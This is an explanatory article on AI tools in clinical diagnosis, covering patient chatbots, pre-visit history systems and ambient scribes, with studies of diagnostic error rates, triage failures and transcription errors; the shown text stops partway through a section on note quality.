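# AI-Assisted Diagnosis from Clinical Conversation: Patient-Reported Symptoms, Physician Oversight and the Accountability Gap

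## How a diagnosis is reached in conversation, and where AI enters

AI-assisted diagnosis from clinical conversation uses artificial intelligence to collect, record or interpret what a patient tells a doctor, to help reach a diagnosis. The clinical conversation is the spoken or typed exchange in which a patient describes a problem and answers questions about it. For most of medical history, only people took part, and the doctor later wrote down what seemed to matter. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, similar software quickly came into use. Patients now describe symptoms to chatbots at home, some clinics have AI interview patients before a visit, and many doctors use it to record the visit and draft the note. In the clinic, a licensed doctor still signs the record. Doctors, regulators and lawyers disagree about how much that signature protects the patient. They also disagree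 about the accountability gap, which arises when no one both had real control over an error and must answer for the harm.

### From complaint to primary diagnosis

A visit starts with the complaint, the reason the patient gives for coming. Suppose a woman of 52 tells her family doctor that she has been tired for two months and gets out of breath on the stairs. Many conditions could explain this, including heart failure, asthma, an underactive thyroid, anaemia, depression and lack of sleep. The doctor takes a history, which means asking when the trouble began, what makes it worse, what illnesses she has had and which medicines she takes. Each answer makes some explanations more likely and others less likely. She has no chest pain and her ankles do not swell, which counts somewhat against heart failure. Her mood is good. The only medicine she lists is a blood-pressure tablet, but when the doctor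 asks specifically about painkillers, she says she has been taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. She also recalls that her stools have been darker than usual.

So far the doctor has relied on what the patient says. The examination adds what the doctor can see and measure. The insides of her eyelids are pale, her pulse is a little fast, and her lungs sound clear. The doctor uses her account and these findings to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem. Anaemia from slow stomach bleeding, which ibuprofen can cause, goes at the top. Heart failure and thyroid disease stay lower on the list until tests rule them out. A blood test then shows too little haemoglobin and very low iron stores. The doctor records iron-deficiency anaemia, probably from a bleeding stomach, as the primary diagnosis, which is the main explanation for the visit and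 the basis for treatment and later care. The patient stops the ibuprofen and has a camera examination of her stomach. The next clinician who opens her record will start from the recorded diagnosis.

Real visits are less orderly. Doctors often have a first idea within a sentence or two and test it as they go, so their list of possible diagnoses and their questions shape each other. A doctor who was not already wondering about bleeding might never have asked about painkillers. Without that answer, the same pale eyelids and blood test would suggest another cause, perhaps heavy periods at 52, and the patient would keep taking the drug that is making her ill.

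After the visit, the doctor writes it up, commonly as a SOAP note, which has four parts. *Subjective* holds what the patient reports, here the tiredness, the breathlessness, the ibuprofen and the dark stools. *Objective* holds what the doctor examined or measured. *Assessment* gives the doctor's primary diagnosis and often the rest of the differential. *Plan* sets out the tests, treatment and follow-up.

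### How often diagnosis goes wrong without AI

Doctors miss diagnoses without AI too, so an error rate for AI means little without a human rate to compare it with. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) provides one of the most careful recent estimates for everyday outpatient care, based on 21 general practices in England. Trained general practitioners (GPs, the British family doctors) reviewed about a hundred randomly chosen adult consultations from each practice for missed diagnostic opportunities, cases where the evidence available would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. Two GPs separately read each patient's record, from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it, and then discussed every case that either had flagged.

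The reviewers agreed on a missed diagnostic opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations (4.3%). The rate was 7.4% among the 1,199 consultations where at least one reviewer saw new diagnostic activity. This second rate is the fairer measure for a tool that proposes diagnoses, because many consultations involve no new diagnosis. The reviewers judged that 33 of the 89 misses caused moderate or severe harm. In 61 of the 89 (68%), something had gone wrong during the encounter, in the history, the examination or the choice of tests.

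These numbers are uncertain. When the two reviewers worked alone, both flagged only 35 of the 207 consultations that at least one of them flagged, and they reached most of their final agreement by discussing the cases. They rated only 32 of the 89 misses as likely or certain, and rated the rest as possible or graded them differently. The consultations date from 2013 and 2014. The method also depends on what someone wrote down. If the woman with the sore knee had never mentioned ibuprofen, or her doctor had left it out of the notes, a reviewer would probably have found no evidence of a missed opportunity. Record review is therefore likely to undercount the errors that matter most here, those in which what the patient said is missing from the notes.

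Other estimates use different denominators. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, summarises a 2014 study by Hardeep Singh and colleagues, which estimated that outpatient diagnostic errors affect about 5% of American adults a year, or more than 12 million people. This rate is per person per year, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate per consultation. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 13% of outpatients across earlier studies.

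The error rate also varies widely between patients and between diseases. According to *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (2022), it is as high as 21% among people who are unexpectedly hospitalized within 14 days of an outpatient visit. For particular diseases, *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates from 2.2% for heart attack to 62.1% for spinal abscess, a rare infection that is easy to mistake for ordinary back pain. A baseline of 4% to 7% per consultation is therefore reasonable for a normal day in a family practice, but not for an AI system tested on a collection of difficult cases, where unaided doctors would miss far more.

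### Four places where AI enters

Most of the newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. That ability lets it hold a conversation, summarise it and reason about it, but it can also "fabricate, omit, and produce confident nonsense", as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. The tools differ mostly in which part of the visit they are used in.

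| Where AI enters | What it receives | What it produces | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that the patient consults alone | Whatever the patient chooses to type or say | Possible explanations, and advice on what to do | The patient, and nobody else unless she passes it on |
| History-taking system before the visit | The patient's answers to its questions | A written history, in some systems with a differential diagnosis | The doctor, usually before meeting the patient |
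| Assistant during the visit | Live speech, or a question the doctor types | Suggested diagnoses, tests or orders | The doctor, while still deciding |
| Ambient scribe | A recording of the visit | A transcript and a draft note | The doctor, who edits and signs it, then anyone who opens the record |

The chatbot has the least information to work with. It cannot look at an eyelid, and no clinician reviews its answer before the patient sees it. Doctors generally assume that patients use chatbots this way. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, most doctors accepted that patients would ask AI general health questions, but nearly half never wanted patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that doctors remain somewhat cautious about AI, particularly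 about patients using it without a doctor's guidance.

Systems that take the history before the visit are older than current chatbots. The Japanese hospital patients in the 2022 study of unexpected admissions had used one such system, which also generated a differential diagnosis that their doctors could consult at the start of the visit. AMIE, a more ambitious research system from Google, conducts the whole diagnostic interview in free conversation. Abdelqader and colleagues describe its performance in simulated consultations as strong.

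Some assistants used during the visit process the speech in the room, while others answer questions that the doctor types. Christopher Sharp, a physician at Stanford, told Scientific American, in *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening* (2026), that his hospital was experimenting with software that prepares orders for his approval when he says aloud, for example, that he wants a chest X-ray to rule out pneumonia. Assistants that rely on typed questions have only the information the doctor enters, so they miss anything the doctor has not heard about, such as the patient's ibuprofen use.

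*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (2026), an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, defines an ambient scribe as a tool that records the conversation with consent and uses an LLM to turn it into a formatted draft, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. At Stanford, doctors record on their own phones and the summary is ready within a minute. Sharp had expected doctors to save a lot of time. They spent much of that time checking and editing instead, but their mental load was lighter.

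The draft includes only some of what was said. Sharp gives the example of a long chat about golf, which the software leaves out. He also recalls a patient who told him about her sister's death. From that part of the conversation, the summary kept only the death and the sister's condition. Sharp was pleased with the note, and this is usually what a doctor wants, but it means that software makes the first decision about which of the patient's words are clinical. What it selects can also be used well beyond the visit. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation in England, lists patient letters, referrals and discharge letters among the documents that such tools write.

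### How many doctors use these tools

In the American Medical Association's survey of January and February 2026, 28% of US doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. The survey's headline figure of 81% is less informative because it combines the 72% who use at least one AI tool with the 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The ASCO Post reported the 81% as the share of doctors using AI.

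Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, found a similar result for scribes: 29% of the doctors it surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used them, up from 20% the previous spring. The respondents were its own members, who may well be keener on software than other doctors. A later Doximity survey found in November that more than half of physicians used AI every day, and that use was spreading from administrative work to clinical decision support (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

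Usage logs don't depend on who answers a survey. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians type medical questions and get AI-written answers. Its monthly users, including physician assistants and nurse practitioners as well as doctors, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, or about 37 million if that share held throughout. Treatment and management made up a larger share.

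Estimates of AI use among UK GPs vary widely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of 1,005 GPs surveyed in January 2025 had never used generative AI in clinical practice. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using ambient scribes, and a third of those users reported errors often or always. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) put current use at 40% of 598 GPs, who on average switched the scribe on for 60% of their consultations. Some of the increase is presumably real growth. Derksen's respondents were younger and more often male than English GPs as a whole, but weighting the sample moved the figure only to 43%, so age and sex do not explain the gap. My best guess is self-selection, since GPs who already use a scribe have more reason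 to finish a survey about scribes.

Adoption was also informal. The GPs in Derksen's study named 34 different scribes, and 63% of current users had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% used one their practice had commissioned.

### Where writing a note becomes making a diagnosis

Abdelqader and colleagues distinguish sharply between a drafted note and an autonomous diagnosis. They class summarising a chart for a doctor to review as low risk, and advise against diagnosis without a doctor's review unless formal evidence and governance support it. The stakes do differ, but the Assessment section of a SOAP note contains a diagnosis, so a scribe that drafts the whole note has to write something there.

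Often the doctor has already stated the diagnosis. If the doctor tells the woman with the sore knee that she is probably anaemic because the ibuprofen has made her stomach bleed, the scribe only has to copy that into the note. But many doctors do not think aloud, and this one might just say "let's check your blood, and leave the ibuprofen alone for now". The scribe could then leave the Assessment section blank, or repeat the symptoms there, which would be accurate but not very useful. Or it could infer what the doctor suspects and write "probable iron-deficiency anaemia from a bleeding stomach", though nobody in the room said that. The inference may well be right, and the doctor may be relieved to approve it, but the software has gone from reported symptoms to the most likely explanation, which is the step doctors are trained to take.

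Billing further blurs the line between paperwork and diagnosis. The American Medical Association's survey groups billing codes with charts and visit notes as paperwork, but an American insurance claim needs a code for the patient's condition. Software that proposes this code is therefore proposing a diagnosis, however the product is labeled.

Some doctors deliberately use AI scribes for more than documentation. Of the 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used their scribes, 20 (9%) asked for help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting a differential diagnosis. Derksen and colleagues class this as use beyond the tools' intended purpose, which regulators also rely on largely when they decide whether software is a medical device.

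## What patients report and what a conversation leaves out

Doctors reach most diagnoses from what the patient tells them. In 1975 Hampton and colleagues studied 80 new patients at medical outpatient clinics. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the one finally accepted. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence for the value of the interview. The result is encouraging for software that works from conversation alone, but doctors took those histories, and patients say much less unprompted. The woman with the sore knee mentioned ibuprofen only when the doctor asked, and no conversation could have revealed her pale eyelids or her iron level. An AI system has only what the patient says or types.

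### Symptoms that nobody mentions

Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, tested how much of a patient's condition a reader could recover from a transcript of the visit. They collected 134 hours of recordings from 439 visits to three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. For 245 of the visits, they also had standard questionnaires about voice, cough or swallowing, which the patients had usually filled in shortly beforehand. Each questionnaire has ten items scored from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse symptoms. The researchers had GPT-5 fill in the same questionnaires from the transcripts and told it to leave an item blank if the transcript held no direct evidence for it.

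GPT-5 left 63% of the 2,730 items blank. The scores it did give differed from the patient's own by about one point on average and tended to understate the problem. The same transcripts were much better evidence of how the visit was structured than of how the patient was doing. GPT-5 also divided each visit into phases such as history, examination and plan, and an author who checked 212 of these phases judged 94.8% of them correct.

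GPT-5 could also have left items blank because it missed answers in the conversation, so one author checked 120 questionnaire items by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on every one. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. A patient whose swallowing doesn't hurt has no reason to bring up pain, so some of the blanks are harmless. And since patients filled in the questionnaires as part of their care, the doctor may have read the answers and skipped the questions. In that case, software working from the conversation would still lack information the doctor had.

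In the voice questionnaire, evidence was most often missing on social and emotional effects, such as feeling left out of conversations. For cough, embarrassment was among the items most often missing. In the swallowing questionnaire, evidence was missing much more often for pain than for effort. The gap on pain matters for diagnosis because *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery* (Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) lists worsening pain or difficulty in swallowing among the warning signs that affect how urgently a patient needs attention.

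Chen and colleagues could not tell why any particular patient left something out. Embarrassment and fear are obvious possible reasons, since a patient who dreads cancer may avoid mentioning a symptom that suggests it. But clinicians asked the large majority of the questions during the history, so patients may also have left things out because nobody asked. A doctor might ask, for example, whether people can hear the patient on the phone but never ask how the patient feels about it.

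### Lay words, loose timing and pointing

Patients' own words often need translating into clinical terms. In one test case by Hua and colleagues, a patient types that he has a "sugar problem" and skipped his "shot". A clinician reads this almost automatically as insulin-treated diabetes and a missed dose. Unclear timing is harder to resolve. "Since the weekend" and "on and off since spring" lead to different lists of possible diagnoses, and the patient may not know which is more accurate.

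Patients in test cases for medical AI usually report their symptoms more clearly and completely than real patients do. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the cases in one prominent chatbot study. The imaginary patients gave exact durations and counted their inhaler doses, and half of them supplied vital signs or laboratory values. Real patients leave things out and get things wrong. They describe sensations indirectly, run separate symptoms together and dwell on irrelevant details.

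Language and culture add to the difficulty. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compares real consultations from India and the United States with acted and LLM-written ones. It reviews earlier research describing how Indian patients use everyday idioms and metaphors for their symptoms and mix English with a regional language, sometimes within one sentence. One of its examples is a head that "will burst in pain", which could be a figure of speech for a bad day or a sudden severe headache that needs an emergency scan. When a patient says "It hurts here", a doctor can see where they are pointing, but an audio recording doesn't capture the gesture, even if the software transcribes every word correctly.

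Recordings of real consultations are scarce because they are so private, and developers often train and test their software on acted or LLM-written ones instead. Shailya and colleagues found that the LLM-written Indian consultations drifted towards American habits of conversation, and that the invented patients answered with uniform confidence and stock phrases of thanks. Good results on such consultations are weak evidence that the software will work for a hesitant patient who mixes two languages.

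### Members of the public with a chatbot

A large randomised trial, summarised in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), measured how much gets lost when ordinary people describe a medical problem to a model. The 1,298 participants, a sample that reflected the UK adult population, each received scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them either to use an LLM or to a control group that could use any source. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*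 (2026).

The models on their own identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to figures Hua and colleagues quote. Participants with an LLM made no better decisions than the control group.

Bean and colleagues found that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that small differences in how they phrased a question produced very different answers. When the model gave the right advice, it often gave wrong advice too, and participants struggled to tell the two apart.

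The participants were not ill, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question about it and cares more about the answer, but may be too frightened or unwell to type carefully. The models are also old, but they scored 94.9% on their own, so they had the medical knowledge. Newer models that know more medicine will not necessarily get more information from the people using them.

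*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a smaller gap of the same kind. In this separate trial, participants judged how urgently a case needed care, consulted a tool and then judged again. Their accuracy was 54.8% before using ChatGPT and 54.2% after. With Ada, a symptom checker that leads the user through a series of questions, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, and the only clear gain was in cases that needed no doctor. When participants started out wrong and Ada advised them correctly, they switched to the right answer only 37% of the time.

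### Emergencies that sound mild

A patient can also give a full and accurate account and still get bad advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health product that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The tests ran from 9 to 11 January, when the product used a version of GPT-5 mini. Each of the 30 scenarios had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had given an opinion. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

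In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That widely reported figure covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 other responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it does well on classic emergencies and badly where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. In one asthma response, the chatbot correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

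Adding measurements to the symptoms and history in each scenario raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Nearly all of the benefit that Ramaswamy and colleagues describe in detail came from minor illness. The chatbot sent 95% of people who could have stayed at home to a doctor when it had no measurements, and 34% when it had them. A negative strep test, for example, let it tell someone with a sore throat to rest. Measurements didn't help in emergencies, where the error rate was slightly higher with them, though chance could easily explain the difference.

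Extra data sometimes clearly made the chatbot's responses worse. In one fictional case, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The chatbot showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when given only the symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

Reassurance from friends had a smaller effect than its odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In borderline cases, an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" changed the recommended urgency in 32 of 240 responses, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Thirty of the 32 changed recommendations stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. In clear cases, the effect was not significant.

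Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, these models underrated the same emergencies in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they kept the ordinary messages but required a single-letter answer.

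Every answer behind the 50% told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has nothing between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the scorers had to count those answers as errors. Many free-text answers also depended on the patient checking something and reporting back, which a single-message test cannot follow up. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. The original 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. Even so, the physicians who wrote the cases would not have accepted an appointment later in the day for an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler has not relieved.

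Patients get no warning of any of this from the chatbot's stated confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high. The chatbots underrated 23 emergencies even though each message contained every fact needed for the right answer, and their confidence ratings were high for all 23.

### Wording, typing errors and tone

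The way patients word their messages affects an AI model's answer even when the medical facts stay the same. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Gourabathina and colleagues changed the tone, sentence structure and demographic details of patients' messages. These changes shifted the models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average.

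Yun and colleagues tested whether a patient's hopeful or doubtful phrasing changes a model's conclusions. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, with one question asking, for example, whether a drug is safe for a condition and the other whether it is dangerous. They gave both versions to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with the same summaries of clinical trials. The hopeful and doubtful versions led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Asking the hopeful question twice gave matching conclusions only 76.2% of the time, so wording accounts for about four points of disagreement, on top of the roughly 24 that arise with no change in wording. The effect grew when the imaginary patient kept pressing the same view over several messages, and it was no larger for plain language than for technical language. These were questions about treatment, so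 the results may not carry over to descriptions of symptoms.

Hua and colleagues tested symptom descriptions, including misspelled ones. On 28 July 2026 they sent four scripted cases to models that approximate the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and skipped insulin, which together suggest ketoacidosis. Across the four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, the models suggested food such as toast and bananas, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. All three models responded to "Chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. They gave advice too early when the opening message sounded harmless, which is how many serious illnesses start.

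When a 60-year-old man with new stomach pain wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", the OpenAI model mistakenly assumed that "drink" meant water and told him small sips were a good idea.

Hua and colleagues then added a short general instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. Home-care advice disappeared from all 12 first replies, but the important fact still did not reliably come out. In separate runs, where a simulated patient answered only what the model asked, diabetes came up before the script forced it in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. The models did better with a patient whose sore calf might have been a blood clot, asking about the long car ride in all six runs. The study had only four cases, one run of each and no doctors for comparison, so it can't establish how often this happens.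 It does show that models current in July 2026 could still miss the one question that mattered, although they gave sound advice once they had the answer.

### When a chatbot has already suggested the diagnosis

Many patients now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, cite a 2025 survey in which 32.6% of 2,002 American adults had used an LLM for a health question. They describe a patient with a small breast cancer who arrives convinced by a chatbot that removing the whole breast offers the most protection. Long-term trials found that, for suitable patients with early cancer, mastectomy gave no survival advantage over a smaller operation with radiotherapy. The surgeon hears a firm preference but doesn't know what the patient typed, what she left out, or whether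 the chatbot's answer changed as she kept asking.

The same thing can happen to a list of symptoms. Suppose the woman with the sore knee had first asked a chatbot about being tired and breathless at 52, and it had suggested the menopause. She might then tell her doctor about poor sleep and hot flushes but not think to mention her stools, which don't fit that explanation. She might also use the chatbot's vocabulary, making its guess sound like something she had observed. The doctor would hear a tidier account than she would have given before using the chatbot, but without the most useful clue.

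Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Sidiropoulou and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis for future studies. A chatbot can also benefit patients by helping them put their symptoms in order and prepare questions. A patient may tell it something she would be embarrassed to tell a person, which would be valuable if it reached the doctor.

Sidiropoulou and colleagues suggest that clinicians routinely ask patients, without judgement, "Have you asked an AI about this?" If the answer matters to the decision, the clinician should work out what the patient understood, which clinical facts the chatbot lacked and what the patient did next, then record this in as much detail as the risk warrants. They don't think the clinician needs the whole transcript. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, want the record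 to include the platform, the data it used and the dates those data cover. They also suggest that services sort AI-generated accounts by risk, so that a sleep diary gets less scrutiny than advice to change a dose.

Neither group has tested its proposed scheme in a clinic. Both schemes would take up doctors' limited time, and Xie and colleagues also worry about fairness, because patients who arrive with detailed AI summaries may get more of the doctor's attention than those who can't afford the tools or don't know how to use them.

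Another approach is to improve what patients type. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. People could learn to give their age, their medicines and when the trouble started, and a patient in the habit of listing every medicine would have mentioned the ibuprofen. Teaching will help less with facts that no checklist covers, because patients have no reason to mention something they don't connect to their symptoms.

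## From speech to transcript to clinical note

An ambient scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe a recording of the visit, and software labels each stretch of speech as the doctor's or the patient's. An LLM then chooses what belongs in the note and drafts it for the doctor to sign. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* that the LLM works mainly from the transcript, so mistakes in the transcript carry over into the note, and drafting adds more.

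### What the microphone picks up

Besides pointing, an audio recording misses the objects a patient shows the clinician. When a patient holds up a box of tablets and says "I take one of these at night", an audio-only scribe has no drug name to write down. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, recorded simulated medication histories in which one pharmacist played the patient and another wore glasses with a camera. Giving the scribe video as well as sound removed almost all of the omissions.

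The transcript then loses some of the sounds the microphone picked up. Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues (2026), in *The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, list hesitation, coughing and difficulty breathing among the meaningful sounds that disappear when speech becomes text. In summer 2026 they ran a competition for fairly small open models that write the note straight from the audio. On 275 recordings, nearly all of them acted consultations, an LLM judge rated 0.3% of the claims in the best team's notes as unsupported by the conversation, compared with 15% to 24% for models not tuned for the task. Models are still some way from making proper use of a cough, partly because the training conversations were computer-generated and synthetic speech doesn't reproduce such sounds well.

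Background noise is a more immediate problem. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to 272 recordings of medical-exam consultations with actors and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. Transcripts are usually judged by their word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Faint steady noise, like that in an office or near traffic, raised this rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%. But the share of notes that a GPT-5.2 grader rated unsafe, meaning they had at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk, doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. When the added noise was other people talking, 67% of notes were rated unsafe even at the lowest volume.

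Errors of only a few words changed the clinical meaning. One patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the noisy transcript had three or four steps. In another case, two hours of intense pain became two days. The software also inserted things nobody had said, including a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. For a patient like the woman with the sore knee, whose main clues are breathlessness on the stairs and dark stools, such errors could point the doctor towards a different illness.

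The absolute percentages depend on how harshly GPT-5.2 graded. The doubling is more informative because the same grader applied the same scale to both sets of notes. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in word error rate when they asked clinicians to rate the clinical impact of individual transcription errors. Neither word error rate nor the other common metrics tracked those ratings well. A vendor's low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that its notes are safe.

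Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard that deletes any safety-relevant statement that the LLM can't back with an exact quotation from the transcript. In the loudest steady noise, this reduced the unsafe share from 40.4% to 33.5%. The safeguard can't catch errors in the transcript itself, so "three or four steps" would pass the check.

### Drug names, short answers and unfamiliar voices

Drug names are hard for speech recognition because they are rare words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, describes two errors. Pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, was transcribed as *plantenzorg* (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart medicine, as a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would spot these at once, but an error that produces the name of another real drug is dangerous because it is easier to miss.

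Speech recognition also struggles with very short answers. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites research on phone and video conversations in which error rates were especially high for sounds such as "Mmm" and "Okay". A review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reports that speech recognition failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. Much of a medical history consists of yes-or-no questions, and a patient may answer "any chest pain?" with only a grunt.

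Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes a study of American home care visits between nurses and patients, in which one Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. All four systems in that study did worse for Black patients, and *Beyond Time Saved* adds that the gap was largest for emotional and social language. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, made more errors for non-native speakers of English. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria (slurred speech caused by poor muscle control) among the conditions that lower accuracy, and several of these conditions are reasons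 to see a doctor.

In a British test reported in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) had one scribe process 70 consultations in which the script stayed the same and the accent of the doctor or patient changed. The number of errors in the notes did not differ significantly by accent, or by the personality that actors gave the patient. Speech impairments mattered much more, depending on the type. Recognition was almost perfect for people with a cleft palate, but fell sharply for people with a phonological impairment, who systematically mix up speech sounds.

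These results conflict less than they seem to. Draper and colleagues counted errors in the finished note, while the American study counted wrong words in the transcript, and an LLM can often guess a misheard word from its context when it writes the note. Draper's team also used mostly synthetic voices, chosen to be intelligible, in controlled conditions, according to a summary of the published paper, *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*. The home-care recordings came from real visits. I expect accents to matter more in an ordinary clinic than in the British test, though perhaps less than the raw word error rates suggest.

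Indian clinics combine most of these difficulties. Jaiswal and colleagues describe government hospitals where a doctor may see more than 200 patients a day for about two minutes each. The rooms are noisy, relatives often speak for the patient, and the mixture of languages is hard to transcribe. AI scribes are already widely used in India, but Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public set of real Indian consultations to test them on. The four organisations they interviewed each relied mainly on their own data and metrics, so a hospital choosing between products has no independent figures to compare.

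### Who said what

If the software attributes the patient's words to the doctor, a complaint can turn into a finding. Swollen ankles that the patient reports belong in the subjective section of a SOAP note, while swelling that the doctor observes belongs in the objective section. Such errors are more likely when other people are in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had corrected drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Others had removed details of another patient's chemotherapy order, which the scribe had picked up when a nurse came in to discuss it.

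Interpreters add a different kind of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two commercial scribes on simulated visits, each scripted with deliberate interpreting mistakes. More than half of these mistakes appeared in the scribes' notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's Spanish appeared more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's English. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would probably have written many of the same errors into the note, but the scribes had recordings of both languages and could in principle have flagged the mismatches.

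### What the LLM leaves out and what it adds

An LLM usually chooses what matters and writes it down in a single draft. Errors in choosing are typically omissions, where the note leaves out something that matters, while errors in writing are typically fabrications, where the note includes something that nobody said or did.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured both during real care at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who volunteered for the pilot used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each doctor to rate about 20 drafts from their own visits. The doctors rated 356 in all, usually within hours of the visit. They scored each type of error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

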